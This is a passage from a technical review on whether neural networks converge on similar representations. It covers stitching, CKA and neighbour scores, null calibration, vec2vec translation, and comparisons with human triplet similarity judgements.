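Bansal and colleagues found closer agreement. They stitched networks trained on labelled images to *self-supervised* ones, which learn from images without labels and get a simple classifier only at the end. The penalty stayed within about five percentage points at every layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the penalty for one such pair never exceeded three points, while CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 between layers. The connecting layer could not alone explain these low penalties, because stitching in an untrained network gave a high penalty, especially at the later layers.

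In one experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 only to separate animals from objects, then stitched its early layers to the later layers of a standard ten-class network. Up to about halfway through the network, these early layers worked as well as the standard network's own. The representation had therefore kept distinctions, such as cat from dog, that its training labels did not include. But the later layers had already learned from labels for all ten classes, so the result does not show that a person could teach those distinctions with a few labels.

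Stitching also tests only whether B encodes the information that A's late layers use. If A classifies tank photos by their brightness, stitching its late layers to a B that encodes only brightness won't reduce accuracy.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, removed the need to train a connecting layer. They chose some reference items, or anchors, a₁ to aₘ, and replaced each vector f(x) by its similarities to theirs:

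r(x) = ( cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(aₘ)) ).

Rotating two vectors together does not change the cosine of the angle between them. Two networks that differ only by a rotation therefore produce the same r(x), and a decoder trained on one network's similarities also works on the other's. Huh and colleagues describe an encoder trained on English that worked with a decoder trained on French. The method still requires knowing which anchors correspond across the two networks, and how much r(x) can represent depends on the choice of anchors.

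### Agreement among 78 vision models, and between vision and language

Huh and colleagues tested whether more capable models have more similar representations. They compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using the neighbour score with k = 10. To measure ability, they trained linear readouts for 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. The models that solved most tasks had very similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

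The models differed in design and training data as well as ability. The collection included 17 vision transformers (a newer type of network) of various sizes, 60 convolutional networks trained on a wide range of real and synthetic images, and one untrained network. Strong models may therefore have had similar representations partly because their designs and training data were similar.

On the 1,024 captioned pictures, the better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures with captions, matched the language models most closely, but further training on ImageNet classification weakened the match.

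The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that an average item shared 1.6 of its 10 neighbours. Two unrelated sets of vectors would share about 10/1,023 of their neighbours, or 0.01, before accounting for the choice of layers. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They also found only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same modality. The trend became clearer when they restricted CKA to nearest neighbours and reduced the number of neighbours. The agreement they found was mostly in which items are close together, and much less in the overall layout.

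The average also hides differences between individual pictures. Using the same 1,024 pairs, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the representations of four vision models onto a common average and measured how far each model's vector for a picture was from that average. Agreement between vision and language models was up to twice as high for pictures on which the vision models agreed with each other as for pictures on which they disagreed. An overall score can therefore misrepresent how much models agree on an unusual photograph, such as one of a tank under a tarpaulin.

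### Translation without paired examples

If two clouds of points have the same distinctive shape, it should be possible to lay one over the other without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole passage. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages. It learns to map both sets into a shared space and back out again, under several constraints:

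- A second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to defeat it.
- A vector translated to the other space and back must return to its starting point.
- The inner products between vectors must survive the translation.

To test the result, they translated vectors of new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other model's space was the right one. For models built on different base networks, the nearest candidate was right 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair. Without translation, the figure was 0%. Models that shared a base network provide much weaker evidence, because their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation.

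The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia text, and they transferred well to most tweets but poorly to medical records. Between models with different base networks, the candidate nearest to a translated medical record was the correct match 1% to 60% of the time. Jha and colleagues also looked up the ten disease descriptions closest to each translated record. For the same pairs of models, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% when a single model embedded both the records and the descriptions.

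They regard the transfer of disease concepts absent from the training text as evidence of a universal representation. The low rates suggest that specialised concepts transfer much less reliably than everyday ones, though part of the loss may come from the translator rather than the underlying models. Translation into CLIP's space was also weak, with at most 35% correct. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy was 1% with 10,000 vectors from the source model, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million.

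Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted the harder match between pictures and words. They averaged a vision model's vectors over all the pictures in a class, and a language model's vectors over several phrases naming the class. They then looked for the assignment π of pictures to names that minimises

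Σᵢⱼ ( d_image(i, j) − d_text(π(i), π(j)) )².

If the vision model puts cats near dogs and far from planes, the correct names should show the same pattern. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to ten classes, few enough to check them all. With DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model, the best assignment named 80% of the classes correctly on CIFAR-10 and all of them on a similar set with pictures from ImageNet. Random assignment would name 10% correctly on average.

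These problems are small, and their classes are very different, such as cats and lorries. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues selected subsets of 100 classes on which the vision and language models already agreed well. This selection requires knowing the correct pairing, so the results show that some sets of classes can be matched, not that an arbitrary set can. Even on these subsets, accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, and the clearest successes had fewer than 40 classes. The researchers do not expect the method to work for abstract concepts. If two classes have similar distances to everything else, swapping their names would also barely change how well the distances match.

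### What the networks may be agreeing about

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes that networks agree on which attributes each item has. In this model, an item's vector is approximately a sum of attribute directions:

f(x) ≈ Σₐ zₐ(x) · mₐ(x) · dₐ,

where zₐ(x) is 1 if the item has attribute a and 0 if not, mₐ(x) is the weight that the network gives to the attribute, and dₐ is its direction in that network. Only the list of attributes is common to all networks. Two items that share many attributes will be close in any good network, but different weights and directions can change the distances between items that share few. This would explain why Huh and colleagues found clearer trends among near neighbours than in CKA.

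To test the idea, the study trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. It used 30 representations from language, vision and mixed models, and each dictionary had 16,384 features. For most pairs of representations, especially when the two came from different modalities, the neighbour score was higher on the sparse features than on the original vectors.

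This supports the proposal but does not settle it. The study discarded features that were active on more than 10% of the inputs, and separately found that subtracting the average vector also raises agreement. Some of the gain could therefore come from removing what nearly all the inputs have in common. The largest models tested had about 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the largest current models.

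The study also ranked English words by frequency and compared text models on 500 words at a time. Agreement declined steadily as the words became rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/√frequency, which is what we would expect if each network estimates a word's attributes from a limited sample. Networks may therefore agree least about uncommon concepts, where a labeller most needs them to have a good representation already.

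### What agreement between networks can show

Agreement is useful because it can carry a finding from one network to another. Suppose a linear map M takes the first network's vectors close to the second's, so that g(x) ≈ M f(x). If a readout w recovers a concept from g, then

w · g(x) ≈ (Mᵀw) · f(x),

so the readout Mᵀw recovers approximately the same concept from f. The approximation can still fail for a concept that occupies a small direction. In the example of the signature forms, the readout for "exactly one signature" gave a weight of −20 to the small coordinate AB/10. If M reproduces that coordinate with an error of just over 0.025, the readout can shift by more than one half, which is enough to reverse the label.

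The same algebra would carry over a readout for brightness as well as one for tank type. Shared features may also be much cruder than concepts. When Schnaus and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, agreement fell steadily as they shuffled more, as one would expect if the models had learned related concepts. Agreement also fell steadily with untrained vision networks and with raw pixel values, although the scores were lower. Schnaus and colleagues suggest that pictures of related things often have similar colours, as with the green landscapes behind farm animals.

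Networks can also have similar representations because they share an architecture. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks that process a sequence step by step. For each of three small tasks, CKA grouped the networks trained on that task by architecture.

The captions and class names in these experiments came from people, so a match between pictures and words is some evidence that vision models separate broad human categories such as cats and planes. But nobody asked people which pictures they found alike. A high score between two networks shows that they organise the inputs similarly, though people might organise them differently.

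## Checking a similarity score for chance, model size and coarseness

A similarity score of 0.6 between two networks means little without knowing what two unrelated networks of the same size would score on the same items. The score may also be too coarse, since two networks can both separate dogs from lorries but differ in how they represent everything else. Three studies from 2026 raised these problems with the comparison of vision and language models by Huh and colleagues, but reached different conclusions about what similarity remains after such checks.

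### Why unrelated networks score above zero

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced part of the problem to width, the number of coordinates d in a network's vectors. Suppose two representations consist of unrelated random numbers with variance 1. The covariance between a coordinate of one and a coordinate of the other should be zero, but in a sample of n items it never is exactly, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d₁d₂ such pairs of coordinates, so if C is the table of all these covariances,

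expected ‖C‖² = d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

CKA divides this total by a quantity that grows more slowly with width, so the chance score is of order d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items. When both representations have the same width, it is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Real networks usually have lower chance scores, because a few directions account for much of their variance.

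In a space with very many dimensions, nearly all pairs of random vectors are close to perpendicular, so each item resembles only itself. Any two tables of inner products then look alike, whatever the items are. Gröger and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a simple model of two partly related representations, where CKA approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows and the number of items stays fixed, however weak the true relationship.

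The neighbour score hardly has this problem. An unrelated network in effect picks its k neighbours at random from the other n − 1 items, so the expected score is

k / (n − 1),

which is 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items at any width. RSA also stays near zero for unrelated data, because it is a correlation.

Depth also inflates similarity scores when researchers keep only the best-matching pair of layers. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 pairs, and the highest of M chance scores can exceed their average by an amount that grows roughly with √(log M). When Gröger and colleagues simulated networks made of pure noise, the best CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so a chart of similarity against model size could slope upwards even if the models' representations were not converging.

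### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance alone would give. Their procedure, *null calibration*, works as follows for a picture-caption comparison:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model, and again keep the highest score.
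3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report the calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

If the raw score is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.60, the calibrated score is (0.65 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.13. A perfect score stays at 1. The shuffled runs must include the search for the best layers, because correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

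A positive calibrated score shows that the similarity depends on the correct pairing, but not what information the networks share. Two networks that encoded only a photograph's brightness would also get a positive score, because their representations would be more similar under the correct pairing than under shuffled ones.

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the capability of the language model:

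| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappears after calibration. A correlation of 0.45 is still not negligible, but the unbiased version of CKA gives a clearer result. It already subtracts most of the effect of width, so its trend before calibration probably came largely from the search over layers. They also tried a form of CKA that responds mainly to the distances between close items, and found no agreement on it after calibration. The models agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those items were.

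On this basis they propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because representations can have the same neighbourhoods without having the same overall geometry, but not the other way round.

Calibration removed most of CKA's growth with capability, but all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both the global and the local measures. The growth with capability matters for predicting future networks, while someone who wants to teach a concept to an existing network needs to know how much the networks agree now.

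### What happens when better matches become available

A neighbour score well above chance can still come from coarse agreement. In a set of 1,024 pictures of mixed subjects, the closest match for a photograph of a car may be a photograph of a bus, because the set has nothing closer. In a language model's representations of the captions, the bus may be the closest match for the same reason.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for each model's nearest neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to 15 million captioned pictures. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This means that the two models went from sharing an average of 1.35 of an item's ten neighbours to sharing 0.08. With k = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

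Models of the same modality agreed much more often. In collections of up to a million items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA chose the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of the captions, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so for 35% to 45% of the pictures, so agreement is still possible in large collections. Koepke and colleagues use a photograph of a car to show how a vision model and a language model can make different but reasonable choices. Given enough candidates, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

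Agreement on about fourteen broad categories would be enough to produce the original score of 0.135 among 1,024 items. Suppose two networks sort the items into the same groups, each of g items, but choose neighbours at random within a group. The chance formula then applies to the group instead of the whole collection, and the score is k/(g − 1), which is 0.135 when k = 10 and g = 75. As the collection grows, the groups grow too, so the score falls if k is fixed and stays level if k grows in proportion. Koepke and colleagues found this pattern, and the score barely changed when they set k to one hundredth of the collection.

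Agreement on fourteen categories alone would give a score of only about 0.00001 in a collection of 15 million items, so the measured score of 0.008 includes some finer agreement. However, most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues show from the largest collections are near-duplicates that their filter missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

The drop also appeared with other vision and language models, and when the researchers reselected the best layers for each collection. Another AI model wrote descriptions of about 500 words for a million of the pictures. These raised the scores but did not stop them from falling, so poor captions were not the main cause either.

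The neighbour score is also sensitive to how many pictures share a caption. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of pictures per caption from one to twelve, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA hardly changed. The nearest neighbours in the vision model were other pictures with the same caption, but those in the language model had to be different captions. A low neighbour score can therefore arise because many pictures fit one caption, as well as because the networks organise pictures and words differently.

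### Whether stronger language models still match vision models better

In the collection of a million pictures, stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2 better than weaker ones did when k was 10. The trend returned when k was one hundredth of the collection, which suggests that Huh and colleagues had measured an improvement in coarse agreement.

Koepke and colleagues also extended the original test on 1,024 items to 55 language models, 19 from the earlier study and 36 newer ones. They fitted a line to the older models and checked how well it predicted the newer ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average, with R² between −0.58 and −1.75. Stronger models had stopped becoming more similar to DINOv2. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction (R² of 0.49) or by HellaSwag, a test of common-sense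 sentence completion (R² of 0.30). When they replaced the neighbour score with calibrated CKA or RSA, the trend failed on those two measures as well.

The newer language models were open-weight models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, not the leading closed ones. The vision models stayed fixed at four sizes of DINOv2, which may limit how high the agreement can go. The flattening is therefore evidence against a simple extrapolation, but it does not show what would happen if language and vision models improved together.

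### Broad categories and fine order

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, whose class labels separate broad structure from fine, to find out what the models still share. Their ceiling was the agreement between two vision models given the same photographs. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling in CKA, but only 51–58% in RSA. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the vectors vary most, while RSA counts the order of all the distances equally.

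They then rebuilt each representation using only its strongest directions. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. For pairs of models of the same modality, it fell by at most 0.02. The weaker directions therefore contain real information, which models of the same modality arrange similarly but vision and language models arrange differently. Longer descriptions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions cannot explain the whole gap.

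Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. However, when they computed RSA separately within each class, agreement across modalities reached 77–85% of the ceiling, well above the figure for all photographs together. The models agree to a fair extent, then, on which photographs within a class are alike. In a set with a thousand classes, nearly all pairs of photographs come from different classes, so much of the shortfall in overall RSA must come from comparisons such as whether a particular dog is further from a certain lorry than from a certain spoon. Few intended concepts depend on such comparisons.

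### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two properties by using a global measure that ignores distances.

Their measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The tree is built by going through all pairs from the closest to the furthest and adding a link whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. A tree of n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. In the earlier example of six pictures on a line, network 1 links cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–car, car–bus and bus–plane. Network 2 has the same links, except that it joins the horse to the cat instead of the dog. The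 trees share four of their five links, so the score is 0.8, even though the horse and the car are four units apart in network 1 and one unit apart in network 2.

On the 204 model pairs, the calibrated tree score gave almost the same results as the neighbour score. Every pair scored significantly above chance, agreement generally grew with model size, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

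They then counted each shared link only to the extent that its length also matched, with the weight

exp( −|log D₁ − log D₂| / t ),

where D₁ and D₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and a smaller t is stricter. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. The average scores, as a share of the score without weights, fell at nearly the same rate at both scales:

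| Strictness | Neighbour score | Tree score |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 86% | 83% |
| t = 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| t = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is inevitable, since the weights can only lower a score and the last row in effect requires lengths within about 1% of each other. You et al. emphasize the trend with model size more, which flattened at both scales as they made the test stricter. The same pattern appeared with another definition of distance and with models of video and text.

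The tree is a less independent test of global structure than it seems. If no distances are tied, it contains every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. A high correlation with the neighbour score is therefore unsurprising. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not be long and that other kinds of global structure might behave differently.

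### How the three readings fit together

Koepke and colleagues reply to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about 1% of the set, so a score based on them measures coarse agreement even though it looks local. In their view, the "local" agreement that survives calibration and the "global" agreement that fades both reflect the same coarse overlap. They add that the original captions are short and noisy, which limits how much agreement any measure can find. With longer descriptions of the same 1,024 pictures, calibrated CKA between vision and language models rose from 0.66 to 0.82 and RSA from 0.48 to 0.64.

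The first part of this reply is convincing. Gröger and colleagues varied k only from 10 to 100, so they never tested finer neighbourhoods. In DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.72 among 1,024 items and 0.89 among a million, so "neighbours" in the small set could be quite unlike each other. But coarseness does not explain why two measures of the same 1,024 items gave such different trends. The distinction between links and distances drawn by You and colleagues explains the difference better, although they also used only small sets and did not test whether shared links persist in dense collections.

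The safest combined reading is that vision and language models agree on broad groupings but much less on exact distances. The substantial CKA and RSA scores with long captions show that the models still roughly agree on distances. Computing the tree and distance-weighted scores on a million items could show whether the shared links reach below the level of categories.

### Networks that fit together without sharing information

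Stitching, which tests whether one network can use another's representation, may also be misleading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found an early sign of this when they connected a late layer of one small image classifier to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the connecting layer was finding a representation that led to similar outputs but differed from the one the second network normally receives.

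Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks that rely on different cues. In one experiment, each digit always had its own background colour. They stitched the early layers of a network that had learned to classify by colour to the late layers of one that had learned to classify by shape. At every layer they tried, the combination did better than the shape network alone. In the tank parable, the stitching test could likewise match a network that sorts by brightness with one that sorts by tank type.

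The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a network on plain coloured squares, stitched it to a digit classifier, and trained the connecting layer to turn each colour into a particular digit class. The combination classified the squares with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit classifier on real digits. The later layers of an ImageNet classifier even classified artificial clusters of random noise with 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for the intact network on photographs. Smith and colleagues also joined an ImageNet network, without its final layer, to the final layer of a birdsong classifier. The combination sorted ten classes of photographs with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for the birdsong classifier on its own task.

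Smith and colleagues think these combinations worked largely because the representations formed well-separated clusters, which a simple layer can map onto the clusters of another network. When they added noise that blurred the clusters, accuracy fell. Not every combination worked, however, and the noise clusters reached less than 5% accuracy at the earliest layers of the ImageNet classifier.

A low stitching penalty therefore shows that a representation separates the classes in the test, but not that it uses the same information as the other network to do so. The later study *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts this criticism and argues that standard stitching fails because it ignores each network's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the network's response the same.

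### A broad concept and a fine one

Suppose the intended concept is "dog". Agreement on categories this broad passes all three checks. It is above chance, it persists in large collections when the neighbourhoods grow with them, and it does not require matching distances. A capable vision model and a capable language model will probably both place most dogs near other dogs, which should make the ordinary cases easy to learn. The scores are weak evidence of agreement about the boundary of the concept, because wolves and wolf-dog hybrids make up such a small share of most collections that two networks could disagree about all of them without visibly changing the average.

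Suppose the concept is "a dog that is limping". A vision model may group photographs of dogs by posture, while a language model may group their captions by breed. Agreement between the two models gives almost no reason to expect that either has a convenient representation of limping. Agreement between two vision models is more useful because it holds at a much finer level of detail. If one vision model represents limping well, another may too, though both could be relying on the same misleading cue, such as a bandage.

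It may still be possible to read a fine concept from a model's representations when agreement is low. Models of the same modality arrange fine detail consistently, so they must encode a good deal of it, and a readout can use a direction too small to affect any similarity score, as in the example of the signature forms. Testing for a fine concept therefore requires labelled examples of that concept.

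## Comparing networks with human judgements of similarity

Researchers can directly read the numbers that a network assigns to a photograph, but psychologists have to infer how people organise concepts from people's judgements. To compare a network with people, a researcher gives both the same task and checks how often the results match.

### How psychologists measure human concepts

In the triplet odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has treated the suit and the car as the most similar pair. If a tie replaced the flamingo, the same person would probably pick the car. The task therefore defines the similarity of two objects as how often people pair them across many third objects.

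Much of the research relies on one collection of these choices, which covers 1,854 everyday objects from a database called THINGS. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 12,340 people recruited online judged 4.7 million of these triplets. People often disagree about a triplet, so even the best possible model could predict only about 67% of individual choices, a limit called the noise ceiling. Random guessing would predict 33%.

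In other tasks, participants may rate the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 10, or rate how typical an item is of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). In a match-to-sample task, they see one picture and then choose which of several others goes with it. This task needs no language, so young children and monkeys can do it too.

Similarity judgements also depend on the wording of the question. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* ran the triplet task with three sets of instructions, which told people to compare objects by appearance, by function or by where they would find them. The THINGS task didn't specify a basis for comparison, so the choices reflect whatever people had in mind, which may not be the distinction a labeller cares about.

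Averaging can make agreement look stronger than it is. *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models* (Carstensen, Frankland and Favila, 2025) compared 26 vision models with similarity ratings and found that distances in the models explained 87.1% of the variance in distances derived from the ratings. That figure comes from sorting the pairs of pictures into 100 groups and averaging each group, so it probably describes the overall trend better than it describes individual pairs.

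### Fitting an embedding to the choices

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) turned triplet choices into vectors that researchers can compare with a network's. The method gives each object i a vector xᵢ with no negative numbers and uses the inner product as the similarity, Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ. The probability that a person pairs objects a and b, leaving out c, is then

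P(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [ exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc) ].

A computer adjusts the vectors to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers to zero. Suppose the two dimensions are "artificial" and "colourful", and the suit is (1, 0), the car (2, 0.5) and the flamingo (0, 2). The similarity is 2 for the suit and the car, 1 for the car and the flamingo, and 0 for the suit and the flamingo. The model predicts that 67% of people will leave out the flamingo, 24% the suit and 9% the car.

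Because rotation preserves inner products, the choices alone cannot determine the axes. The non-negativity constraint and the penalty rule out most rotations. The remaining axes are often easy to name, though the names are people's interpretations of the objects that score highest on each axis.

The 2019 study found 49 dimensions, and later work with more data found 66. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists dimension labels such as "food-related", "tubular", "red" and "weapon-related or danger-related". Objects' values on the 66 dimensions predict 64.1% of new human choices, close to the noise ceiling.

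### Which human dimensions networks share

Du and colleagues gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5, a language model, received the name and a short definition of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model, received photographs. The researchers then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's answers.

For GPT-3.5, 31 of the 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with some human dimension, and for Gemini 42 did. This is a lenient threshold, because a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84% of the variance unexplained. The human, GPT-3.5 and Gemini sets all had dimensions for animals, food, transport and technology. The models' dimensions were often finer than the human ones, for example separating livestock from wild animals. But neither model had a dimension for "red" or "black". GPT-3.5 may have lacked them because definitions rarely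 mention colour, but that does not explain why Gemini, which was given the photographs, lacked them too.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used internal vectors instead of answers. The vectors came from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and represented 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. For each of 20 million triplets, they paired the two images whose vectors had the largest inner product and counted the third as the odd one out. The embedding derived from the network's choices had 70 dimensions, and the one derived from human choices had 68. Pairwise similarities from the two embeddings correlated at 0.55. The best-matched dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the correlations gradually declined across the other matches.

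The network gave more weight than people did to how things look. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as "food-related". Many more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed meaning and appearance. Four other networks showed the same bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

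The training objective probably partly determines how well a network matches human similarity judgements. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared networks that shared an architecture and training images. Those trained to predict a language model's embeddings matched human judgements better than those trained to predict category labels.

Dimensions with the same name could still differ between the network and people. VGG-16 had an "animal" dimension on which some animals scored very low, while cages and wire mesh scored high. These errors appeared only in the direct comparison with people, because standard methods for visualising what a dimension responds to had made the network's dimensions look consistent. Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to find which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable fraction of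 triplets, the network and people chose the same odd one out for different reasons. Matching choices are therefore weak evidence that a network would apply a concept as people do in unusual cases, such as an animal in an unfamiliar setting or an empty cage.

### Answers in text and measurements on internal vectors

Language models are trained on many passages in which people compare things. A model might answer a triplet question by reproducing these comparisons, in which case its answers would reveal little about the vectors a readout has to use. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) provided early evidence of this problem. It used several tasks to estimate how the same 30 concepts relate to one another. The estimates were consistent across tasks for people but not for language models.

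Du and colleagues compared answers with internal vectors directly in two open models, using 48 objects:

| Correlation of similarities | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers and its internal vectors | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Model's answers and human choices | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Internal vectors and human choices | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Llama's answers and vectors matched human judgements about equally well, but matched each other only moderately. Qwen2-VL's answers matched human choices much better than its vectors did. Those vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language part had used them, so the gap does not prove that the model was repeating what people say. It does show that anyone planning to train a readout on a particular layer should test that layer rather than rely on the model's answers.

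Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, measured the vectors of LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained only to predict text. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model produces the word that matches a definition. The prompt contained some example definitions, each followed by its word, and then a new definition such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, the model produced the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers treated the vector computed just before the word as the model's representation of the concept.

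Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average vector was correct for 91% of objects. On the THINGS triplets, these vectors predicted 52.4% of human choices, just over halfway from chance to the noise ceiling of 67.7%. The first version of the study, *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, had reported 63.2%, which would have been close to the ceiling. Errors were most common when people had relied on colour or texture, partly because the participants saw photographs and the model was given definitions.

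The vectors also contained more detailed information than one would expect from the triplet score. Xu and colleagues used them to predict how people rate items on 52 scales, such as the speed of different animals or the age of people who wear different clothes. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was above 0.5 on 48 of the scales, with a median of 0.82. Vectors can therefore get a mediocre overall similarity score even when many specific properties are easy to recover from them.

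The model learned these vectors from human writing too, so measuring them does not answer the objection from shared data. That objection matters little, though, to someone who wants to teach a human concept. Xu and colleagues also caution that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text, so the vectors may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

Text answers and internal vectors are also both weak on features tied to the senses and to movement. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues studied about 4,400 words and found that the models' ratings matched people's poorly on these features. A labeller whose concept depends on how something looks or feels has good reason to prefer a model trained on images.

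### Category boundaries and typical members

Older psychology experiments allow a different test because they recorded both which items belong to a category and how typical they are. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) combined three of these datasets into 1,049 items in 34 categories. For each of more than 40 language models, it used a standard algorithm to group the items' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories.

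The clusters matched the human categories well above chance in every model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger, and word vectors from the early 2010s came close to recent models. Broad categories seem easy to learn from patterns in which words occur together.

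The models did much worse on typicality. For most of them, the rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. These ratings were compared with the vectors that a model looks up for each word before it processes any context, whereas Xu and colleagues found high correlations after a model had read a definition. That may explain part of the contrast. The tasks also differ, since a model can encode how fast a cheetah is without placing the most typical animals closest to the centre of the category.

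Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do, giving up nuance for efficiency. The evidence for this is weaker because their measure gives better scores to tight clusters. The clustering algorithm is designed to find them, whereas people did not form their categories for that purpose.

The typicality result matters to labellers who need to find borderline cases. In the datasets, people rated a dress as typical clothing and a bandage as much less typical. If distance from the centre of a category does not track typicality, labellers cannot use it to predict which items people would find doubtful, and have to choose those cases by hand.

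### Geometry, relations and cultural categories

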